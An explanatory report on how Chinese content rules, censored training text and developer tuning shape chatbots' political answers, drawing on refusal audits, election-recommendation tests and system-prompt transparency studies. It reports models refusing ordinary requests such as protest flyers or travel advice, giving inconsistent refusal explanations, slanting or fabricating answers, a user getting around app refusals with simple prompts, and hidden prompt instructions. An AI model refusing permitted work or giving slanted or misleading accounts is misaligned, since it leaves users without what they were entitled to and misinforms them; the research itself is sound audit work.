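Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own computers. The weights are only one component of a developer's chatbot app. The input and output filters, rules on restarting conversations and account limits stay on the developer's servers. The release may also omit the app's system prompt, and the published weights may be a different version from the one in the app.

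A model can meet the 90% pass mark while producing banned content in response to 100 of 1,000 risky questions. The app's filters may block most of those answers, but all of them would appear without the filters. The filing rules also apply to services, not to the weights themselves. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

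Yu compared the downloadable and online versions of several models in early 2024. When asked in Chinese whether China has the rule of law, the downloadable version of Baichuan's model answered that political interference can affect the legal system, while the version on Baichuan's website answered that Chinese courts exercise their power independently. These answers show how the two versions can differ, but they are weak evidence of the cause, because Baichuan's model sometimes changed its answer between languages and Yu did not establish that the two versions had the same weights.

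A model's political stance can differ little between the company's website and the downloadable version. In one test, DeepSeek's answers favoured the Chinese government in both. Tuning and data selection change the model's weights, so every copy starts with those changes. Companies that host a published model can then retrain it or add their own system prompt.

When a service runs a model on a phone, the 2025 standard requires a security module that checks the output against a keyword library, keeps logs and downloads new keywords whenever the phone is online. The module therefore filters answers that the model generates without a server.

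### Enforcement and the rules of 2026

The Carnegie Endowment, as quoted by Pan and Xu, reports that specialised CAC teams audited Chinese models with a strong focus on "appropriate" responses to politically sensitive questions. Without these audits, developers could easily pass a self-assessment using questions they wrote themselves. The audits also force developers to prepare for questions they haven't seen, which gives them another reason to err on the side of caution.

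From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign called "Clear and Bright: Rectifying the Abuse of AI Technology". The CAC's own report, which Pan and Xu quote, lists some of the changes companies made. Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, which affects what its future models learn. The security company 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved their filters, the models they use to recognise and block politically sensitive and pornographic content. The report is the regulator's account of its own success and gives no before-and-after measurements, but it shows that the state pressed companies to act on political content specifically.

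A second campaign began in April 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, summarises the official results of the first phase. The authorities took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content. They also removed nine open datasets that broke the rules, which could affect how many companies' models are trained. The targets included unfiled services, weak filtering, missing labels on AI-generated content and deliberate contamination of training data. The published totals do not show how much of this concerned politics.

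Companies again reported changes at different points in the process. Alibaba improved how it blocks keywords and matches content against known material. Zhipu built a model to review text and other media, and DeepSeek added checks for abnormal data before training. Huawei's app store began to check whether AI apps had completed their filing, so an unfiled chatbot may now also lose distribution through the store.

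The register has grown quickly. The table's figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
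| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color notes that these figures count services and applications, not models or companies. They show how widely the filing system applies but not how strict it is, because the notices list only the services that completed the process. Nobody outside the regulator knows how many applicants gave up or what others had to change.

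The new rules of 2026 mostly extend the system to other products. On 15 July the CAC announced the first seven filings for AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, so foreign brands now go through the same process as Chinese ones. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect the same day. As Merits & Tree describe them, they deal mainly with emotional dependence, privacy and the protection of children and older people, and have little direct bearing on political answers. A broader law may follow. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI law.

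## Separating Chinese rules from Chinese training data

A Chinese chatbot may refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests because its developer trained or filtered it to comply with the state's content rules. It may also give a distorted account because censors removed most honest accounts from the Chinese web before anyone collected training data there. The government is responsible for both causes, but only the rules are a policy on chatbots. Censored text can affect any chatbot trained on Chinese web pages, including those from American companies that Chinese regulators don't supervise.

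If the rules are the main cause, a chatbot's answers should depend on where its developer is based. If censored text is the main cause, the answers should depend on how much Chinese text the model learned from and on the language of the question. But the rules also restrict what Chinese developers may use as training data, so part of any data effect in a Chinese model is also an effect of the rules.

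### Refusals and false answers

In a 2026 study in the journal PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) and five were American (Llama 2, an "uncensored" version of it, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The questions covered events that censors had deleted from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports on China, and subjects whose Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they could not always reach that number with Ernie Bot.

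When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "sorry" and "I am unable", with a limit of 100 characters, so they could miss a long refusal that gives reasons. Their method matched human judgements more than 90% of the time.

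They also checked whether answers were "completely inaccurate", meaning that they missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek's rate was the highest, at about 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had the lowest rates of the four Chinese models, at around 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models. But BaiChuan's figure may understate how often its answers were inaccurate. Refusals made up 60% of its replies, so the 8% can't include them. If the 8% is a share of all replies, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate.

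Pan and Xu sort these false answers into refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a refutation, the model disputes the premise of the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him that way, and added a reminder to obey the law. In avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. An answer about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". In one fabrication, a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

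The fabrication is the most striking of the three answers, but it is weak evidence of a rule. Pan and Xu acknowledge that models often invent answers when their training data contains little on a subject, and Chinese censors suppress information about dissidents such as Liu. The official phrasing in the other two answers could come from compliance training, but a model could also have picked it up from state media.

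### Three checks on the role of the rules

Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to see whether Chinese training text could explain the gap by itself. (Ernie Bot was not part of this comparison.) Let R(C, zh) be the refusal rate of a Chinese model asked in Chinese, R(C, en) its rate in English, and R(A, en) an American model's rate in English. The total difference has two parts:

R(C, zh) − R(A, en) = [R(C, zh) − R(C, en)] + [R(C, en) − R(A, en)].

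The first bracket is the effect of changing the language within one model, and the second is the difference between the two models in the same language. If censored Chinese text were the whole explanation and affected only answers in Chinese, the second bracket would be close to zero. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the differences between Chinese and American models were much larger than the differences between languages.

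This rules out the idea that a Chinese model is censored in Chinese but not in English. Training data could still have an effect, because models carry over what they learn in one language to others. A model trained mostly on censored Chinese text may reproduce some of its omissions in English, and a model that learned to refuse from Chinese examples may also refuse in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it (trained on its output). Asking questions in English is therefore a poor control for what a model learned in Chinese.

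The American models' answers in Chinese are better evidence. GPT-4o can complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, so it very probably learned from them, yet it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. Newspapers that ignore a protest don't print a refusal to discuss it. Censored text can therefore teach a model to leave things out or describe them in official terms, but a habit of refusing more likely comes from later training or a filter. Pan and Xu also report a refusal that a shortage of text can't explain: DeepSeek wouldn't give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

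In another check, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive of the 145 questions, which did not concern dissidents or repression. A general difference in the models' ability, their reticence or what their customers want would therefore not explain the pattern. But Pan and Xu chose these questions partly by confirming that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on them. The more sensitive subjects are both riskier for a developer and harder to find in Chinese text, so either Chinese rules or Chinese training data could explain more refusals there. Questions about Xi Jinping could help to separate the two, since Chinese media write about him constantly and a model that refused them would not be short of material.

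The last check compares models from before and after the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The tested ChatGLM was based on a version from before that date, and it refused much less often than the later Chinese models. American models changed little over the same period. However, ChatGLM is the only early Chinese model in the comparison, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain its openness. China also had censorship laws before August 2023. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* lists a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 provisions on online content among the rules that apply to Chinese models. The new measures also can't explain why ChatGLM already refused more often than any of the American models.

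A later result makes the academic explanation more plausible. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four models' replies to 32 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen used propaganda framing in 94% of its replies and DeepSeek in 78%, while GLM, from the same family as ChatGLM, was notable for its factual accuracy. By then the rules had been in force for years and applied to all three developers. ChatGLM's low refusal rate in 2023 may therefore have reflected its developer's choices more than its release date.

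Pan and Xu say their study "does not establish a causal linkage" between regulation and censorship in the models. The models it compares differ in many ways besides the law that applies to their developers. Still, general explanations such as weaker technology look insufficient given the results, and the refusals in particular are hard to explain by training text alone.

### State media without a rule

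Waight and colleagues (Nature, 2026) studied the other cause, state influence through text that any developer can collect. They assembled 530,694 newspaper articles they had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for long passages shared with these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from the web. About 3.1 million of its roughly 190 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

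The matches were concentrated in political text. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still collect most of this material from other pages that had copied it.

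No outsider can search the training data of ChatGPT or Claude in this way, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included such text.

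The pretraining experiment with Llama 2 compared the effects of scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The researchers asked the original model and the versions trained on 64,000 examples whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news described the system as a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

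The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful part of the experiment because it holds the events constant and changes only how the government controls the text. It doesn't measure the size of the effect in a commercial model, since models tend to retain best the text they were trained on last, which here was the added text. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese, and to some extent to English. This is direct evidence of the carry-over between languages that weakens Pan and Xu's comparison.

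Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers to hide their original language. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair from OpenAI's models was more favourable to China, and Claude 3 Opus did the same for Anthropic's models, so each judge also rated its own answers. The Chinese answer won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The pattern was the same for questions that real users had written about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In an earlier test with human judges, Chinese answers to questions that were not about China won 52.8% of the time, which is no better than chance, so a generally warmer tone in Chinese doesn't explain the result.

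Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to satisfy a Chinese regulator with these answers, so censored text can produce a pro-government slant even without a rule on chatbots. But the language comparison alone doesn't show that state media cause the slant, since people who write in Chinese may hold more favourable views of the government for other reasons. The pretraining experiment makes state media a more convincing explanation.

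The team then studied 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the two Claude models answered about 134 questions per country in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than those in English. For countries with a free press, the answers differed little, or the English ones were even the more favourable. This correlation fits the theory well, though unfree countries differ from free ones in many other ways. Waight and colleagues concede that no single piece of their evidence is decisive.

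### Why a small language gap can mislead

The team repeated the tests on newer models because those in the paper were old by the time it appeared. The *Model Audit* on its website covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 828 questions about six countries. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The *Cross-National Audit* also reproduces the link with press freedom.

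DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between the languages. Its Chinese answers about China received 59% of the judges' votes, where 50% would mean no difference. But its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, and described the country's political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy", so the Chinese answers had little room to be more favourable. The small gap therefore does not show that state influence on the model is slight.

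The *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by also comparing different models in the same language. It treats each model in each language as a player in a tournament, which makes 18 players, and fits a strength s to each so that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ),

where i beats j if judges find its answer more favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Odds of 40 to 1 correspond to a win in about 98% of comparisons. In the original study, DeepSeek-R1 had likewise given more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in both languages.

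OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models were probably both trained on Chinese state media, so its presence alone doesn't explain why their answers differ so much. DeepSeek may have used a larger share of Chinese text, or it may have tuned its models to give approved answers. The tournament measures the combined effect of all the differences between the developers, including the rules they work under.

The replication also drops any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, often on the grounds that they should not interfere in other countries' affairs. Excluding these questions makes the comparison of the remaining answers fairer, but it also hides the effect of any policy that makes models refuse.

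### Two scripts for one language

Researchers can also look for the effects of censored text by changing the script instead of the language. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones, so text in traditional characters comes less often from the censored mainland web. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term censorship bias for what a model learns from text that remains after deletion, alteration and self-censorship. They trained a classifier to recognise such text with 91% accuracy and found evidence of censorship bias in every model they tested.

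According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, the seven models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Their answers were more neutral, less opinionated and closer to censored text when the researchers wrote a question in simplified characters than when they wrote the same question in traditional ones. Each model showed a statistically significant difference on at least one of four kinds of measure. With four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a model with no bias would have a 19% chance of showing a significant difference on at least one. Chance is very unlikely to explain the differences in all seven models, but it is a more plausible explanation for any single model's result.

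Ahmed and colleagues' design isolates the effect of censorship better than a comparison between Chinese and English, because the words and grammar hardly change, but it doesn't isolate it completely. People in Taiwan and on the mainland also have different political opinions and read about different events, and a model may adapt its answers to the reader that the script suggests. Censored text made answers more neutral, whereas scripted news made Llama 2 openly favourable to the government. A test that measures only praise of the government would therefore miss the shift towards neutrality caused by deleted criticism.

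### American models that refuse to criticise

American models also refuse some criticism of the Chinese government, although refusals have so far looked like the clearest sign of Chinese rules. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models from six companies, including Meta. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and the Board normally reviews Meta's decisions on what users may post. In March 2026 the researchers asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

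All the questions were in English and came from an internet address in Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
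| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor writes that the models are "somehow reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive countries". The table shows this pattern in some models but not others. The size of the average effect is uncertain. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, as expected with only ten places, running from 2.8 to 27. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used a different set of politically sensitive prompts and found that the country concerned had no effect on refusals.

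Direct compliance with the law is the least likely explanation for the American models' refusals. The requests came from Australia, where a limerick mocking Thailand's king is legal. DeepSeek is the only one of the six companies whose home country imposes these content rules on it, yet the gap between restrictive and permissive places was about as large for Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as for DeepSeek's models. Taiwan doesn't fit a legal explanation either, because it protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other permissive places.

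Training data could have taught the models which governments punish their critics, but that information doesn't by itself make a model refuse. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer against Thailand's king. Gemini 3 Flash presumably learned from much the same web text, yet it refused none of these requests. The difference more likely comes from how Google tuned each model.

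Developers' caution, combined with what the models know about each country, explains more of the results. Most models refused to write protest flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get someone into trouble. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive governments. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Overall, the models were less willing to recommend supporting restrictive governments, whereas absorbing those governments' propaganda should have made them more willing.

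The Board points out that the models' explanations are weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it could not write a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", then wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump. The Board could not determine what caused the gap, but it suspects that training data produced some of the weaker differences and later training the more consistent ones. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, notes that neither this test nor the research by Waight and colleagues shows deliberate manipulation of American models by Beijing. Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

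DeepSeek differed from its competitors much more clearly in its opinions than in its refusals. DeepSeek V3.2 was favourable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them, and R1 in 84% of 56, compared with 2% for Grok 4 Fast and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Pan and Xu's study, refusals were enough to distinguish Chinese models from American ones. But Pan and Xu asked for facts, which American developers have little reason to withhold, while the Board asked for protest material, which some of those developers evidently treat as risky. A refusal to say who Liu Xiaobo was is therefore better evidence of Chinese rules than a refusal to write a flyer.

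### Evidence from DeepSeek's servers and weights

Since DeepSeek publishes its weights, researchers can test the same model with and without the company's filters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to measure how far a model's answers departed from those of mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1 departed consistently, but a copy on Amazon's cloud service did not. On US political topics, neither version stood out. If both ran the same weights, censored pretraining text can't explain the difference, which must come from something outside the weights, such as a filter or a system prompt.

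The Board reached R1 through Google's cloud service, with Google's content filters off, and still got refusals and strongly favourable opinions on China. Part of the stance therefore appears to be in the weights. The Board's test and the one run through Amazon used different questions and measures, and Amazon may have set up R1 differently, so the two tests don't show how much the weights contribute.

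A filter is the clearest evidence of a policy, because training a model on censored text would not create one. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* studies this overt blocking using information that leaks from the services' communications. It argues that training alone is too unreliable to meet China's strictly enforced standards, which gives companies a reason to add filters.

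If the stance is in the weights, the model may lack the facts or may have learned to withhold them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two ways others have reduced R1's censorship. Some trained it further on factual answers to questions it used to avoid. Others identified the parameters most associated with censorship and removed them, after which the model reportedly answered sensitive questions without refusing and kept most of its general ability. Removal is more informative because it adds no facts, whereas further training may supply missing ones. If the edited model's answers are accurate, R1 had learned the facts in pretraining and was withholding them.

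Research on a model's internal workings can locate such a tendency without explaining its origin. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 associated with alignment with the Chinese government. It describes a test of the feature's effect using 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and Falun Gong. The feature could have come from state media in the pretraining data or from tuning the models to comply with Chinese rules.

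The pattern of refusals gives a little more evidence of their origin. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen however the user framed them, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as requests became more extreme. One would expect refusals to depend on the subject alone if developers had trained the models on a list of forbidden topics. Amazon's Nova was the one notable exception among the non-Chinese models, as it also treated subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party differently from others, by 38 percentage points. Chinese rules don't explain why an American company's model would do so.

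The cleanest experiment would tune two copies of one pretrained model in the same way, except that only one copy would also learn to comply with the content rules. No developer has published such a comparison. Bladon and Bent came closest with Qwen 2.5, which was nearly neutral on China before post-training and strongly favoured it afterwards. The change can't have come from the pretraining text, which was the same for both versions. But Alibaba did more in post-training than teach the model to comply with the law, and it has not disclosed which examples or instructions produced the shift.

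## What developers disclose and what stays hidden

Alibaba's silence about its post-training is normal in the industry. Most providers also keep their system prompts confidential and instruct their models never to reveal them, according to Neumann and colleagues. xAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish prompts. But a published prompt describes a chatbot's policy only if it matches the text the model receives, and readers can't confirm that from the prompt alone.

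### The published prompt and the running prompt

xAI's repository shows how far the two can diverge. The three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 are missing from its published history. On the night they took effect, someone who had read every commit would have had no warning. A repository of this kind is a copy for readers. Unless the product loads its prompt directly from those files, an employee has to keep the two in step, and a change may reach users before it reaches the repository or without ever reaching it.

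xAI also never published the May edit about South Africa. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, explain that they could not include it in their experiments for this reason. Published prompts also go out of date. The version of September 2025 is no guide to Grok 4.7, which researchers tested more than a year later.

Users can partly check a published prompt by asking the chatbot for its instructions. Willison found in July 2025 that Grok readily repeated its prompt, including the line telling it not to mention its guidelines unless a user explicitly asked. If the recited prompt matches the published one, the published text probably reached the model, although a chatbot with web access could have found the file online. A match also doesn't rule out instructions that the chatbot left out.

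Neumann and colleagues use Anthropic's public archive of Claude's prompts to trace a change in the rules on fiction. An earlier prompt allowed sexual or violent themes within limits, but a version from some months later prohibited "graphic sexual or violent creative writing content". The archive shows what Anthropic changed but not how much Claude's answers changed as a result. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their prompts.

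OpenAI and Google make more general public statements about political answers. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, compared five developers' commitments before the 2026 US midterm elections. OpenAI says its models should avoid political bias and take voting information from a partner, Democracy Works. Google describes its tools as designed to be "reliable, neutral, and offer a range of perspectives". Prem and Kshirsagar found no specific policy for Meta's chatbot, and they did not test whether the companies kept their commitments. An outsider can't run a replay test on a commitment to be neutral.

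OpenAI uses system prompts to change its models' behaviour quickly. When GPT-4o began flattering users too much, the company said, as quoted by Neumann and colleagues, that it had made "updates to the system prompt to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". Publishing prompts may also become less useful. Some researchers have proposed models that write and revise their own instructions as they learn which ones improve their answers. A published copy of such a prompt could soon be out of date.

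### Two models and 479 elections

In October 2026, hidden text complicated a widely reported test of political bias. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the midterms. (By then, press reports called Grok's developer SpaceXAI.) The researchers used both models through their APIs, with web search on. In each question, they gave only the name of the race, demanded one candidate and told the model not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports the results from Convovo's public data. The main sample had 479 races for Congress and state governor, and each model answered three times per race. Some of the table's figures are calculated by subtraction from those 林 reports.

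| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended Democrats in 97%. Those percentages cover only answers that named a Democrat or a Republican. Of all 1,437 answers, 66% of Grok's named the Republican and 75% of GPT's named the Democrat. The split is still very large, but each model refused more than a fifth of the time, even when told to choose.

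A forced choice shows how consistent a preference is but little about how strong it is. A model that slightly prefers the Democrat in every race will name the Democrat every time, and so will a model with a strong preference. The user in the question also reveals no political views, so no answer could be right for that user. The local electorate made only a limited difference. Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology site TechCrunch, says that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and that Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

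The two models also used different sources. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, Reddit, the Associated Press and Axios, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three. Grok tended to search for the candidates' views on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more often for their views on healthcare and abortion. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democrat.

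Grok does not always prefer conservative sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. According to its subtitle, Grok "loves reading the New York Times". Grok may have turned to voter guides because it was asked for a single name, and voter guides recommend candidates, which newspaper articles usually don't do.

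At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races without web search and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok refused in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean was "in the weights" and that Grok's came from its searches. In a full run of 479 races, with names and parties listed and search off, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43.

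The conclusion about GPT is fairly well supported, since its preference persisted without any web pages. But the question included party labels, so GPT could have chosen by party without knowing anything about the candidates. The conclusion about Grok is weaker. As 林 points out, the full run changed two things at once, because the original question had not listed the candidates. A model that refuses in 27 of 30 races has hardly revealed a position, so the refusals may have hidden its lean. Grok also chose its own search terms before reading any results, so something in its weights or instructions must have led it to look up crime and immigration. Parikh himself suspects that both models were searching for reasons to justify leans they already had.

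Every request to Grok also contained about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. That is roughly 900 English words, enough for a detailed policy on elections. Parikh called the tokens potentially "hidden instructions", but they could equally contain a description of the search tool, the date and some general safety rules. Comparing the token count with search on and off would show whether some of the tokens belong to the search tool, but only xAI can disclose the text itself.

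The discovery also affects how to read other tests of Grok. Timoneda used the API to compare Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, and The New York Times used it for its 2025 tests. If xAI was already adding text to API requests then, the version the newspaper called "Unprompted Grok" had instructions too.

### What the app adds to the API

OpenAI denied that Convovo's result described its chatbot. "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions," a spokesperson told TechCrunch, and pointed out that the prompt had explicitly demanded a recommendation. When the researchers asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps the same question, both declined to answer.

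Independent evidence supports OpenAI on this point. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent the same questions through the users' accounts. Some questions stated a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for. Before the election, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in only 2 of 576 answers to these questions, even though they gave it more basis for choosing than Convovo's questions did.

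Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that about a week after the election, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 34 of 616 cases, and most of those suggested were Democrats. Citations changed even more. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, and afterwards none did. OpenAI may have switched off an election-season setting that had also discouraged recommendations. But the researchers had also changed the question from whom the user should vote for to whom the user should have voted for, and ChatGPT may treat a question about a past vote as less sensitive. The public policy named Democracy Works as a partner, but only an audit showed how often ChatGPT cited it and that the citations had stopped.

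Anthropic has made a similar objection to another study, by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit tested seven chatbots on voters' questions and found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three questions about how to vote. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because part of the research used the API. The researchers answered that their internal comparison of the API and the website had produced similar results, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

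Both companies are right that an app can behave differently from its API. But their objection also implies that the app's political answers depend on components missing from the API, such as a system prompt, a filter or a search setting, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Parikh says he later used simple prompts to get around the apps' refusals and that the recommendations largely matched his API results, but he gave no figures. If he is right, the apps' policy hides the models' preferences from most users without removing them. Those preferences could still affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

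### Detecting a change from the answers alone

A user who gets a different answer than before can't easily tell whether the developer changed anything. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter in West Virginia who reminded ChatGPT that it had once refused to discuss politics with him. This time it offered to compare candidates by criteria of his choice. OpenAI might have changed the prompt or the model, or he might have phrased his request differently, but the same question can also get different answers on the same day.

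Kröger and Barkett's method separates a real change from this random variation. It adapts a test that Levin and colleagues had devised for a different purpose, finding out whether someone has copied a secret system prompt. The auditor writes n questions on a sensitive subject, asks each one k times to get a baseline, and asks them all again later. Another program turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the embeddings from each round and compares the averages μ₁ and μ₂ by their cosine similarity,

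s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|),

which equals 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they move apart.

The value of s means little by itself, because two rounds of answers would differ slightly even if nothing had changed. The auditor therefore takes the 2k answers to each question, shuffles them and deals them into two new groups of k, then recalculates the similarity across all the questions. After many shuffles,

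p = (number of shuffles with similarity ≤ s) / (number of shuffles).

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a similarity as low as the real one, p is 0.012. Kröger and Barkett report a change whenever p is below 0.05. Shuffling only within each question matters because answers about abortion always differ from answers about taxes, and mixing them would hide a smaller difference between the rounds.

The method was tested on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with five questions per experiment. Some system prompts told the model that it held a particular religious belief. Others told it that it believed in a conspiracy theory but should not mention this openly, and the questions were about politics in general. The Grok 4 experiment compared xAI's published prompt with a second version, written for the experiment and biased towards a conservative Christian worldview. The method detected the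 biased prompt in all 37 comparisons and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons of the original with itself. Across all experiments, it missed 10 of 454 real changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons without a change.

All 37 comparisons behind the Grok result involved the same edit, so they show that the test reliably detects that edit, but its performance on others is unknown. Giving a chatbot a religion is also a bigger change than telling it to treat media viewpoints as biased. The method has to work on subtle edits to be useful, since users often notice crude ones themselves, as they did in May 2025.

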